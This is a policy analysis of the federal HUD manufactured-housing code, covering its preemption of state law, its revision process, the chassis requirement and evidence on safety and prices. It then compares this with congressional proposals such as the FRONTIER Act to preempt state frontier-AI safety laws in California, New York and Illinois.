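In 2026 Congress also had to ask states to change laws that the preemption clause does not cover. That year's *21st Century Road to Housing Act* expanded the federal definition of a manufactured home to include homes without a permanent chassis, the steel frame on which a home travels. States have their own definitions for purposes such as titles, taxes, insurance and lending. Each state must now certify every year that it treats homes without a chassis like those with one. A state that misses the deadline must prohibit the manufacture, installation and sale of homes without a chassis if its law does not recognize them.

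### When a home turns out to be faulty

Complaints can go to the manufacturer, the state or HUD. A manufacturer that discovers a defect covered by the federal standards must write to the buyers within a reasonable time, describing the defect, the risk and the repair. It must keep the name and address of each home's first buyer for this purpose. HUD can also order a manufacturer to notify buyers, after giving it a chance to present its views.

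The manufacturer must repair the home for free only if the defect creates an unreasonable risk of injury or death and can be traced to the manufacturer's own error in design or assembly. If it cannot make an adequate repair within sixty days, HUD may order it to replace the home or give a refund, minus depreciation if the owner has had the home for more than a year. For other defects, the manufacturer may say in its notice that owners must pay for the repair. Some of the cracked floors in Nader's letters would probably fall into this group, and the homes' owners would have to rely on a warranty or a lawsuit.

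Buyers who have not yet taken delivery of a home get more help indirectly. If HUD or a court finds that a home on a retailer's lot does not meet the code, the manufacturer must buy it back or pay to have it fixed. The maximum civil penalty, last adjusted in June 2025, is $3,650 for each violation and $4,562,282 for a related series of violations within a year. Anyone who knowingly and willfully breaks the law in a way that threatens a buyer's health or safety can also go to prison for up to a year.

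### How HUD revises the code

Until 2000 HUD wrote the standards itself, after consulting the Consumer Product Safety Commission and taking public comments. Since then a consensus committee has drafted them. HUD appoints its twenty-one voting members. Seven are producers or retailers, seven represent consumers, and seven are public officials or members with a general interest. The consumer members and three of the seven in the last group may not have a significant financial interest in the industry, or take pay from it while they serve or for a year afterward.

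The committee must consider revisions at least once every two years, and a proposal needs the votes of two-thirds of the members, or fourteen votes. Neither the producers nor the consumers can block a proposal alone, but either group can do so with one ally. The committee must also prepare an economic analysis and consider how each standard would affect the price of a home.

HUD publishes the proposal within thirty days and passes the public's comments to the committee, which can revise the proposal. The HUD Secretary must then adopt, modify or reject it within twelve months of receiving the original version, and publish reasons for any change or rejection. The Secretary can bypass the committee in an emergency or if the committee has been too slow to answer a request. Otherwise, the U.S. Code voids any change HUD adopts without following this procedure.

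A Secretary who misses the deadline must appear in person before the housing and appropriations committees of both chambers within thirty days to explain why. If the Secretary stays away, the law caps what HUD may spend from manufacturers' fees at the level of the last fiscal year before the amendments, adjusted for inflation, until the Secretary appears. The sanction is embarrassing but fairly weak, because a missed deadline neither puts the committee's proposal into force nor lets states act in the meantime, as missing the 1992 deadline on insulation did.

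The committee's work on the chassis shows what its members contribute. HUD had long read the law to require a permanent chassis under every section of a home, including the upper floors of a multistory one. According to HUD's *Revising the Definition of “Manufactured Home” to Lower Housing Costs* (2026), the department brought the committee a draft rule in June 2025 that would drop the requirement for upper floors. The members approved it unanimously, with technical changes. They replaced "ground floor" with "lowest floor" to avoid confusion over homes with basements, and found a new place for the serial number, which manufacturers usually stamp on the chassis. Makers of modular homes, who build to state and local codes, objected in writing that the change would blur the distinction between modular and manufactured homes, but none of them came to the meeting.

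HUD published the proposal for comment about a year later, in June 2026. Congress went further the next month and made the chassis optional for the whole home. The law was enacted on July 11, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comparison of Selected Versions of H.R. 6644*. It also says that any federal agency's energy standards for manufactured homes have no legal effect until HUD adopts them through the committee process. At the time, HUD was still preparing a rule on energy recommendations that the committee had made in 2022.

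### Is the code a physical specification?

Since 2000 the law has required each standard in the HUD Code to be "performance-based and objectively stated, unless clearly inappropriate". The code, which is Part 3280 of HUD's regulations, contains both performance-based rules and rules that describe the house's physical features. The performance-based rules are a better guide to regulating an AI model, which has no fixed physical form.

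| Subject | Requirement | Type of rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | In Zone I, resist a horizontal pressure of 15 pounds per square foot and a net uplift of 9; in Zones II and III, resist the loads from design winds of 100 and 110 miles per hour | Performance |
| Heat loss | Average loss through the outer surfaces of at most 0.116, 0.096 or 0.079 Btu per hour, per square foot, per degree Fahrenheit, from the warmest zone to the coldest | Performance |
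| Formaldehyde | Emissions in a test chamber of at most 0.05 parts per million from hardwood plywood and 0.09 from particleboard | Performance |
| Room size | At least one living area of 150 square feet, and ceilings at least 7 feet high over half of each habitable room | Design |
| Chassis | A permanent chassis, until the change in the law in July 2026 | Design |

Under the wind rule, an engineer calculates the loads and chooses a frame that can carry them, rather than using a prescribed number of studs or straps. The heat rule is also flexible. Its limit applies to the home as a whole, so a manufacturer can install larger windows and make up for them with more roof insulation. Both rules vary by region, so even a uniform national code does not require the same house everywhere.

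The formaldehyde rule is harder to classify. It is a performance standard for the boards, since their maker can use any glue that passes the test. For the whole home it works more like a restriction on materials, because it does not limit formaldehyde in the indoor air. Wisconsin's displaced rule did limit it. Judged by the act's later preference for performance standards, the state's rule was arguably the better kind. HUD has since cut its limits for boards well below the 0.2 and 0.3 parts per million it set in 1985.

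The permanent chassis requirement is the clearest case of a design rule that outlived much of its purpose. A home needs a frame and wheels on the road, but the rule meant that two steel beams usually stayed underneath it for good. In a single-story home, the beams' weight helps keep the wind from overturning it. HUD concluded that beams on an upper floor had no essential structural purpose once the section reached the site. They restricted where a staircase could go and added more than 2,500 pounds for the lower floor to carry. Manufacturers told HUD privately that the requirement added about $4,800 to $6,700 to the cost of a multistory home. They stood to gain from a looser rule, so the figures may be high.

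The rule lasted partly because it also defined what the act covered. Removing the chassis requirement from the definition therefore widened the range of homes that can qualify for federal preemption. HUD's *Next Generation Manufactured Housing Action Plan* calls for new standards on how to lift, transport and connect these homes. It also proposes a performance-based code for buildings with five or more dwellings. HUD's *Manufactured Home Construction and Safety Standards* (2024), a set of revisions based on the committee's recommendations, allows up to four dwellings in a manufactured home.

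Performance rules can still go out of date. The coastal wind warning on every data plate refers to an engineering standard from 1988, and that warning was still in the eCFR in August 2026. A manufacturer may choose how a home resists the wind, but HUD decides which edition of the engineering standard the manufacturer must use to calculate the load.

### Permission to depart from the code

Since 1984 manufacturers have been able to ask HUD for permission to use designs the code prohibits, which HUD calls "alternative construction". The design must perform at least as well as one that follows the code. The manufacturer must also show that compliance would be unreasonable in that case, or that it wants to research, test or develop a new technique.

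The application identifies each rule the design would break and includes plans, test data or calculations, and an estimate of how many homes the manufacturer will build. The design agency must confirm that the homes comply in every other respect. If HUD agrees, it issues a letter promising to take no action over those departures. HUD can revoke the letter for future homes and, if an experimental design performs poorly, require the manufacturer to bring homes already built up to the code.

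Before they sign a contract, buyers must receive a notice explaining which standards the home does not meet and that HUD considers it equivalent. They can ask for a copy of HUD's letter, and they keep whatever legal rights they had. The letters are not otherwise public, since applications may contain commercial secrets, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how strictly HUD applies the test of equal performance.

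HUD issued thirty-four of these letters for multistory homes. They authorized several thousand homes, but manufacturers built only several hundred. HUD called the process "costly and burdensome". In January 2021, HUD followed the committee's recommendations and added standards for multistory homes to the code, so manufacturers no longer needed a letter to build them.

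## Did the national code make homes safer and cheaper, and has it kept up with change?

Homes built to the HUD Code do better in fires and hurricanes than mobile homes built before it, although other changes probably account for part of the gain. There is little evidence that the code made them cheaper relative to conventional houses. HUD has revised the code quickly after a disaster and slowly at other times. One outdated requirement, the permanent chassis, stayed in the act itself for almost fifty-two years.

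### Fire

The fullest figures come from the National Fire Protection Association, which had co-sponsored the industry's old voluntary standard. Its report *Manufactured Home Fires* (Hall 2011) compared fires reported between 1989 and 1998 in homes built before and after the code. The older homes had 2.6 deaths per 100 fires and the newer ones 1.2, a rate 54 percent lower. Injuries differed less, at 5.5 and 4.3 per 100 fires. An earlier survey, described in Fire Engineering's *A Code That Brings Results*, found a wider gap in deaths, with 3.2 per 100 fires in older homes and 1 in newer ones.

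Fires in the newer homes also spread less. Flames stayed in the room where they started in 55 percent of fires in newer homes, compared with 40 percent in older ones. The gap was larger for fires that began with heating equipment (67 against 47 percent) or cooking equipment (79 against 58 percent). The code limits flammable surfaces near furnaces, water heaters and ranges, so the biggest improvements came where its rules are most specific. This pattern would be harder to explain if newer homes were safer only because they were newer or because their owners were better off.

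The code also requires manufacturers to install smoke alarms. Among homes built to the code, the death rate per fire was 31 percent lower in those with alarms than in those without. An effect of that size would explain only part of the 54 percent, even if every newer home had kept its alarm and no older home had one. Alarms were missing in half of the manufactured-home fires for which fire departments recorded alarm status, and Hall concluded that occupants had removed a disturbing number of them.

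Fires also became less frequent. In 2005–2009, homes built before 1975 had about 1.4 to 1.5 times their proportional share of fires, while those built between 1975 and 1984 had almost exactly their share. Homes built later did only slightly better, and Hall found no evidence that any change to the code since 1976 had noticeably reduced the number of fires. These figures come from limited data, because only 2 percent of the reports from 1999 onward gave the home's year of manufacture.

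None of these comparisons can separate the effect of the code from the effect of the homes' age. By the 1990s a pre-code home had old wiring and an old furnace, and its residents may have been poorer. The comparisons also provide little evidence about whether a federal code was better than state codes, because the pre-code group combines trailers from the 1950s with homes built in 1975 to the latest edition of the voluntary standard. That edition already had the same flame-spread limit for walls and ceilings as the federal code. If every state had adopted and enforced it, some of the improvement would presumably have happened without the federal code.

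In 2005–2009, manufactured homes of all ages still had 30 to 44 percent more fire deaths per 100,000 occupied homes than other one- and two-family houses. Hall first estimated that the rate would remain 13 to 25 percent higher even without the pre-code homes, but the association withdrew that estimate three months later. According to MHProNews (2011), the corrected figure for homes built to the code was 2.4, compared with 2.3 to 2.6 for other houses. The trade site's notice garbles the unit, which is presumably deaths per 100,000 homes. MHProNews' *MHI touts National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) update report* describes a later update that lowered the figure to 1.9. If these corrections are right, a home built to the code is about as safe from a fatal fire as an ordinary house.

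### Wind

Hurricane Andrew struck South Florida on August 24, 1992, and damaged manufactured homes especially badly. HUD responded with stricter wind standards, which took effect on July 13, 1994. They required stronger connections between the roof, walls and floor, more resistant windows and, in the windiest zone, larger studs set closer together.

Hurricane Charley was the first of four hurricanes to hit Florida in 2004. About a week after it struck, a team of engineers rated the damage to 105 manufactured homes in two counties for HUD's *Assessment of Damage to Manufactured Homes Caused by Hurricane Charley*. They picked streets in advance and generally inspected every third or fourth home, adding newer homes to get a large enough sample. They could not determine the age of eight homes.

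| | Built before the 1976 code | Built to the code before July 1994 | Built after July 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes in the survey | 17 | 28 | 52 |
| Structural damage to the roof | 64.7% | 28.6% | 0% |
| Structural damage to the walls | 53.0% | 11.5% | 0% |
| More than one section | 35.3% | 75% | 96.2% |
| Anchors about five feet apart | 0% | 0% | 65.4% |

The differences in roof and wall damage were statistically significant at about the 99 percent level. But the newest homes also differed in other ways, as the last two rows show, since almost all had more than one section and most had closely spaced anchors. Many of the oldest homes stood where the wind was stronger, and their materials had decayed. Charley was also a mild test of the new standards, since the wind pressure on the homes was only about 50 to 75 percent of what the 1994 rule requires a home to withstand.

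A much larger survey, the Florida Department of Highway Safety and Motor Vehicles' *Mobile/Manufactured Home Damage Assessments from Hurricanes Charley, Frances, Ivan, and Jeanne* (2004), had similar results. It covered 152 parks with 29,275 homes, of which about 3,583 were destroyed or damaged beyond repair. None of the roughly 4,056 homes built after the 1994 change suffered serious damage, so the loss among older homes was about 14 percent. The department inspects Florida's factories on HUD's behalf, so it was partly judging its own work. *Damage investigation of manufactured homes in hurricane charley*, by Zhu, Bowles and Mehta, reports that a separate team from Texas Tech University also saw newer homes do much better.

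Florida had meanwhile strengthened its own rules on installation, which federal law leaves largely to states. It began licensing installers in 1996, and after deadly tornadoes it required stronger anchors and straps in 1999. In the older parks, inspectors found straps so rusty that they no longer held anything down. The state therefore deserves some of the credit for the newer homes' survival. Better anchors cannot fully explain it, though, because they do not hold a roof to its walls.

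Preemption also had a drawback. Because HUD had set wind standards in 1976, Florida could not require stronger roofs or walls on its own, despite its hurricanes, and had to wait eighteen years for HUD to raise the federal standard. The homes built in those years are the middle group in the table.

### Prices and shipments

The clearest fall in prices came before the federal code. *Mass Production of Houses in Factories in the United States* (Falcettoni, Schmitz and Wright, 2024) found that the price of a mobile home per square foot fell by two-thirds between 1955 and 1973. By 1973 a comparable conventional house cost almost twice as much per square foot, according to *Learning from the first (and only) manufactured housing boom* (Horwich, 2025), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.

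Half a century later the ratio is much the same. In 2022 a manufactured home cost about $88 per square foot and a site-built one $168, according to Potter's *On Yglesias on Manufactured Homes*. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of home have different features. Pew's *State Policies Could Unlock the Potential of Manufactured Housing* says a manufactured home costs 35 to 73 percent as much as a site-built one. Manufactured homes have remained cheap, but there is no sign that replacing many state codes with one made them cheaper.

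The code does not seem to have raised prices much either. HUD estimated that it added about $380 to the price of a home when it took effect. Dealers' average estimate was closer to $500, or about 4 percent of the cost of a typical single-section home. Administrative requirements accounted for much of the increase. Afterward, the price per square foot of manufactured homes rose more slowly than that of new conventional houses.

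Shipments did far worse than prices.

| Year | Homes shipped | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 60,000 | Early in the postwar boom |
| 1973 | 580,000 | The year before Congress passed the act |
| 1975 | 213,000 | After a recession, with the code not yet in force |
| 1979 | About 260,000 | The code's third full year |
| 2021 | 106,000 | Strong demand for housing |
| 2022 | 112,000 | Less than a tenth of all housing starts |
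| 2024 | About 100,000 | National housing shortage |

Before the slump, the Department of Commerce predicted shipments of 750,000 to 850,000 homes a year by 1980 (Potter, 2022). Annual shipments have never again reached 400,000, and they passed 300,000 only during a boom in the 1990s.

### Did the code cause the decline?

James Schmitz, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed and a co-author of the 2024 study, thinks it did. In his account, mobile homes thrived partly because of towns' hostility to them. Towns had banned them from residential areas for not being real homes, and so could hardly apply local housing codes to them. The manufacturers' association then persuaded 44 states to adopt its own code by 1973. Factories could make standard products for a large market, which justified specialized machinery and gave suppliers a reason to develop new parts.

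In 1971, a trade magazine ran a headline urging conventional builders to "take the low-price market back from the mobiles." Schmitz believes their lobbying shaped the federal law and told Horwich that "the whole HUD code was set up for the industry to fail." The code's fire and energy rules went further than some experts thought necessary, while conventional builders in small towns, where many mobile homes went, often faced no code at all. Schmitz also thinks the permanent chassis raised costs and made the homes look like trailers.

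The dates do not fit the strongest version of this theory. Shipments fell by 63 percent between 1973 and 1975, before the code took effect in June 1976. The 1971 headline shows that conventional builders had a motive, but not that they wrote the law. Consumers made the loudest demands for federal regulation, and manufacturers had their own reasons to want uniform rules. HUD received over 1,000 comments on its first standards, more than 800 of them in favor of adopting the industry's voluntary standard. HUD declined to hand its authority to an outside body, but it based the code on that standard.

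Schmitz has a better case about the recovery. By 1979, with the code in force, conventional housing starts had returned to 85 percent of their earlier peak, while mobile home shipments were at only 45 percent of theirs. Yet a 4 percent increase in cost seems too small to explain the difference, especially since mobile homes were becoming cheaper relative to conventional houses. Mobile homes' share of new housing also rose under the code, from less than 12 percent in 1977 to more than 18 percent in 1982.

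The dates better fit a more modest criticism, that the code may have slowed the industry's recovery by discouraging small firms and new entrants, even if it added little to the average price. In a 1991 history of the mobile home, Allan Wallis pointed out that small manufacturers came out of the recession to face a new system of design approval and factory inspection. A large company could spread the fixed costs of compliance over many homes, but those costs could put a small one out of business.

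Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter *Construction Physics*, blames credit instead. Lenders competed for mobile home loans in the early 1970s and didn't check whether borrowers could repay them. When the recession put many blue-collar buyers out of work, lenders repossessed 10,000 to 20,000 homes a month in the first half of 1975. That is an annual rate of about 180,000, and factories shipped only 213,000 new homes that year. Dealers had to sell new homes in competition with a large supply of used ones, just as lenders were tightening their standards. A report to the Federal Trade Commission reached a similar conclusion and specifically discounted the HUD Code as a cause.

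The timing supports Potter, and the same thing happened again two decades later, with the code in force throughout the boom and the bust. Between 1993 and 1998 the number of subprime lenders in the market grew sixfold, to more than 250. Repossessions then ran at 80,000 to 100,000 a year for several years, and shipments collapsed.

Credit is a less convincing explanation for the past decade, when shipments stayed near 100,000 despite a housing shortage. Potter found that states where mortgages on manufactured homes are common do not build more of the homes than states where such mortgages are rare. Financing is still expensive for many buyers, though. Most states initially title a manufactured home as personal property, like a car, which usually rules out a mortgage. A park owner near Minneapolis told Horwich that even a buyer with good credit faced an interest rate of at least 9 percent in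 late 2024.

Zoning does not explain the original fall either, because it became looser after the code took effect. In American Planning Association surveys, the share of communities that allowed mobile homes on individual lots outside parks rose from 38 percent in 1970 to 60 percent in 1985. Some observers credited the federal code for the change, saying it gave local officials more confidence in the homes. Zoning may still keep sales low, and Pew says outdated rules exclude manufactured homes from most residential areas. But after Washington State told its localities in 2004 to treat manufactured homes much like other houses, Potter could find no effect on shipments. In California, manufactured homes made up less than 4 percent of housing starts in 2022, about half the national share, even though the state has some of the most permissive rules in the country.

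The recession and the lending bust best explain the industry's crash in the 1970s, but nobody has shown convincingly why it stayed small afterward. The code applied everywhere at once, so there were no states without it to use as a comparison. The industry's best years came under state codes that were similar but not identical, and the single national code did not produce the growth one might have expected from a uniform market.

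### How quickly HUD revises the code

HUD can update the code quickly after a disaster, as it did when it published the new wind standards less than seventeen months after Hurricane Andrew. Without a disaster, it has usually taken much longer. Its first formaldehyde standard, for example, took more than five years.

Since 2000 most revisions have started with the consensus committee. Its first set of proposals became rules in 2005, the second in 2013 and the third in 2021, according to a timeline HUD published for the act's fiftieth anniversary. The fourth and fifth sets came out together in 2024, in what HUD called its largest update in more than two decades. The law requires the committee to consider revisions at least every two years, so the two eight-year gaps between rules are long.

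The timeline does not date the recommendations, but other evidence shows some of the delays. HUD proposed the fourth and fifth sets in 2022 and took about two more years to finish them. Its rule on the committee's 2022 energy recommendations was still unfinished in mid-2026, far past the Secretary's twelve-month deadline.

These delays matter more under a federal ceiling than they would under a floor, because a state that notices a problem first can write to the committee but cannot fix the problem within its own borders until HUD acts. The 2021 rule changed the requirements for carbon monoxide detectors, and the 2024 rule added or updated more than eighty of the technical standards the code refers to.

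### The permanent chassis

HUD could change its wind and wiring standards by regulation, but it could not remove the chassis requirement that way because the requirement was part of the act's definition of a mobile home. It could only reinterpret the definition in limited ways, as it tried to do for upper floors in 2026.

Before the act, buyers commonly had the frame, axles and wheels removed and put the home on a foundation, often with a basement. Falcettoni and colleagues argue that the act's definition of a manufactured home made this much more expensive, because a permanent chassis needs a deeper basement and leaves steel beams exposed in the ceiling. But some manufacturers kept making homes with removable chassis for years without asking HUD for approval. HUD effectively ended this in August 1986, when it told its design agencies to reject homes with an all-wood floor frame in place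 of the usual steel chassis. By then shipments had been low for more than a decade, so the chassis requirement cannot have caused the original decline.

The required steel chassis was still a waste of money for most buyers. A 1980 industry study estimated that it added about 12 percent to the cost of a home. Fewer than 5 percent of the homes ever move from their first site, according to research cited in Axios' *New housing law could reinvent the mobile home* (2026). Manufacturers spent decades trying to get rid of the requirement.

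The housing shortage finally gave the idea enough support. Representative John Rose introduced the *Housing Supply Expansion Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which proposed to replace "on a permanent chassis" with "with or without a permanent chassis." Lawmakers put the same change into the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act. The House passed the final bill 358 to 32 on June 23, 2026, and it became law on July 11 without the president's signature, according to Orrick's *21st Century ROAD to Housing bill becomes law without president’s signature* (2026).

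Besides changing the definition, the enacted text requires HUD to consult the committee and issue standards for homes without a chassis. Each of these homes must carry a distinct label and data plate, and the manufacturer must mark the difference on its invoice. This will let lenders and officials tell the two kinds of home apart even if they look identical.

Congress also set deadlines for the states, many of which still mention a permanent chassis in their definitions. Each state has until July 11, 2027, to certify that it treats homes with and without a permanent chassis alike, or until July 2028 if its legislature meets every two years. The certification covers financing, title, insurance, manufacture, sale, taxes, transportation and installation, and HUD can add other areas if the committee approves. An official must attest that the state has taken the necessary steps, such as amending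 its definition. HUD will publish a list of the states that are up to date.

If a state misses the deadline and triggers the ban on these homes, a late certification lifts the ban only if HUD approves. The ban is an unusual penalty because it falls mainly on the buyers and manufacturers the act is meant to help. A legislature could keep the new homes out of its state by doing nothing.

Some states have started to comply. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Regulatory Reform Act of 2026* (2026) adopts the federal definition and automatically accepts any future changes to it. That avoids a problem the states had before 1974, when most had to adopt each new edition of the industry's standard separately.

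The list of areas in which states must treat the homes alike does not include zoning. Potter supported removing the chassis requirement to cut costs, but doubted that this would end discrimination by local governments. They can treat two identical houses differently if the paperwork differs, and the new law ensures that the paperwork will differ.

### Energy rules and the 1992 deadline

Congress has been least willing to rely on HUD alone for energy standards. Under the 1992 law, states could have set their own if HUD did not issue rules by October 24, 1993, to take effect before 1995, according to a note in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*. The states' standards would have had to match a draft from ASHRAE, a professional society of heating and cooling engineers.

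States probably never got to set their own energy standards under the exception. HUD's timeline shows that the department strengthened its energy requirements in 1993, and it lists no state standards adopted under the exception. HUD may have barely met the deadline, which fell on Sunday, October 24, 1993. A passage of the code quoted in HUD's hurricane study carries amendments dated the next day, which appear to come from the same set of changes. The threat of losing preemption may have helped HUD finish on time, although one case cannot prove it.

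In 2007 Congress told the Department of Energy to write efficiency standards for manufactured homes. The department issued them in May 2022 and postponed the compliance deadline a year later. Preemption had protected manufacturers from differing state rules, but they now faced two federal agencies with authority over the same walls and windows.

Under the 2026 act, other agencies' energy standards now have no effect unless HUD adopts them. HUD must adopt minimum standards by July 11, 2027, and update them at least every three years.

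The act left the Energy Department's duties under the 2007 law in place. In October 2026 the Manufactured Housing Institute (MHI), the industry's main trade association, complained that "some conflicting statutory overlap" remained. MHI's *Manufactured Housing Scores Major Win* (2026) reports that Senator Jim Risch had just introduced a companion to the Affordable HOMES Act, which had already passed the House and would end the Energy Department's role. The consensus committee had scheduled a meeting for October 27–28 to consider how to carry out the new housing law.

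Congress did not revive the 1992 penalty. If HUD misses the 2027 deadline, its existing insulation limits will stay in force, and states will still be unable to set stricter ones, because the act provides that nothing in its manufactured-housing provisions narrows federal preemption.

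## Which state AI laws are in dispute, and what has been proposed to override them?

The leading bill in Congress targets three state laws on the most powerful AI models, in California, New York and Illinois. Earlier proposals went much further, and the broadest would have stopped states from enforcing almost any AI law for ten years. Congress had passed none of these bills or proposals by early December 2026. Since the November elections, the leading bill's Democratic sponsor has called for letting states keep stricter rules.

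### What the state laws require

All three laws apply to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. California's SB 53, the earliest, defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon.

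New York also sets its threshold at $500 million, according to The Paypers (2026) in *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois went further in July 2026 with a statute that the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

| Law | Takes effect | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
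| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Rules similar to those in the other two states, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

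The three states' laws mostly set process standards. California, for example, lets a developer choose its own risk thresholds and can penalize it for ignoring them, but does not require a model to reach a set score on a safety test. A company can probably comply in all three states by adopting one framework and meeting the shortest reporting deadline. Mobile-home manufacturers had a harder problem before 1976, because state codes applied to the product itself.

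Colorado regulates how businesses use AI. Its 2024 act covered "consequential decisions" about matters such as jobs, loans and housing, so it would have applied to a landlord's tenant-screening system. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The act never took effect. Legislators postponed it, and then xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the US Justice Department sued. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version drops "many important safety and testing requirements".

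Other state laws each deal with a single use of AI. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. Operators must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user every three hours to take a break, and it must take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. An injured user can sue for $1,000 per violation or for actual damages, whichever is greater.

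### Early attempts to override them

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. This moratorium had exceptions, including one for general laws that treat AI like any other technology, but it would clearly have blocked enforcement of Colorado's act and the frontier laws. The bill set no federal safety rules in their place, whereas the 1974 housing act displaced a state rule only once HUD had a standard on the same subject.

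Senators rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money to fit the rules for budget bills. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz of Texas, then abandoned the deal and moved to strike the provision. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on July 1, 2025.

House Republican leaders tried again that fall, hoping to attach preemption to the annual defense bill. They did not publish an agreed text, and negotiators left preemption out of the final bill in December. Days later, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

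Supporters of preemption then began to offer concessions. Blackburn circulated a long discussion draft in March 2026 that would preempt a fairly narrow set of state laws, mainly those on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk and on digital replicas of people's voices and likenesses. In return, it proposed a federal duty of care for AI developers, online protections for children and the repeal of Section 230, the law that shields internet platforms from many lawsuits over what their users post.

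The White House published a legislative framework on March 20, asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would stop states from regulating AI development at all. States would have kept general laws against fraud and harm to children, control over where companies build data centers, and rules for their own use of AI. The White House also recommended child-safety measures but opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". It offered little in exchange for overriding state frontier AI laws, since it contained nothing comparable to the published frameworks and incident reports that California already required.

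### The June draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the first detailed bipartisan proposal on June 4, 2026. Their 269-page Great American AI Act would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still have regulated the use and deployment of models.

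In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* also lists incident reporting, whistleblower protections and a system of independent verification organizations among the draft's requirements. The draft would also have given a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests AI models and drafts guidelines for them.

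Accounts differed on whether the draft would override the three frontier laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would not. But an explanatory document from Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" them, and the bill gave that word no meaning separate from preemption. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also concluded that the wording could preempt all three. Trahan's document is the better evidence of what the sponsors intended. It also said the draft would preempt a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of a second California law, on watermarking AI-generated content.

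The draft renewed strong objections to preemption that Trahan had already faced. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, had launched advertisements in Massachusetts that week urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws. The sponsors said they had released the draft to get comments before introducing a bill.

### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan turned one part of the draft into a bill, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported. They introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

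The preemption clause in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) stops states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" on three subjects: the disclosure of information about catastrophic risks, outside audits and verification of how developers manage those risks, and the reporting of safety incidents. The word "new" is puzzling because California's law, SB 53, is already in force, yet the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of statute the clause is aimed at.

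The savings clause leaves states free to pass general laws that do not target AI developers, to regulate deployers and users, to protect minors and to set rules for their own purchases of AI. Colorado's rules for deployers and California's chatbot law would probably survive. California's law on training-data summaries would probably also survive in most cases, because the bill covers disclosures about training only if they relate to catastrophic risk. The list of preempted subjects does not clearly include SB 53's whistleblower protections.

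In return for giving up the frontier laws, states would get a three-tier federal system in which each tier adds to the duties of the ones below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks; report critical safety incidents |
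| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for an annual compliance audit; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years | Let a federally licensed organization assess continuously whether its safety measures are adequate |

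Violations could cost up to $1 million each per day. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and enforce the federal rules, somewhat as state agencies enforce HUD's code. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development or use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million per day. None of the three state laws gives officials a comparable emergency power.

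The bill's preemption clause protects anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, but the federal duties start at 10^26 operations. A company that trained a model with half that much computation would have no duties under the federal act, yet a state could not order it to disclose how it handles catastrophic risks. The bill lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds as technology changes, but not lower them.

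The bill could also create a gap in timing, because large developers would have at least a year after enactment to publish a framework, but the preemption clause has no delayed start. One supporter of the bill, quoted in a release archived by Capitol Releases, wanted to make sure "that state laws are not preempted until their federal replacements are ready". The 1974 act preempted state laws only once their federal replacements were ready.

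The narrower bill won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer and technology group, had objected to the scope of the June preemption but backed the new version, according to a release from Representative Trahan's office. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) was less enthusiastic. The July version also included a change that favors the industry. It dropped the June preemption's three-year expiry date, which would have forced Congress to revisit the issue.

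### The Senate talks

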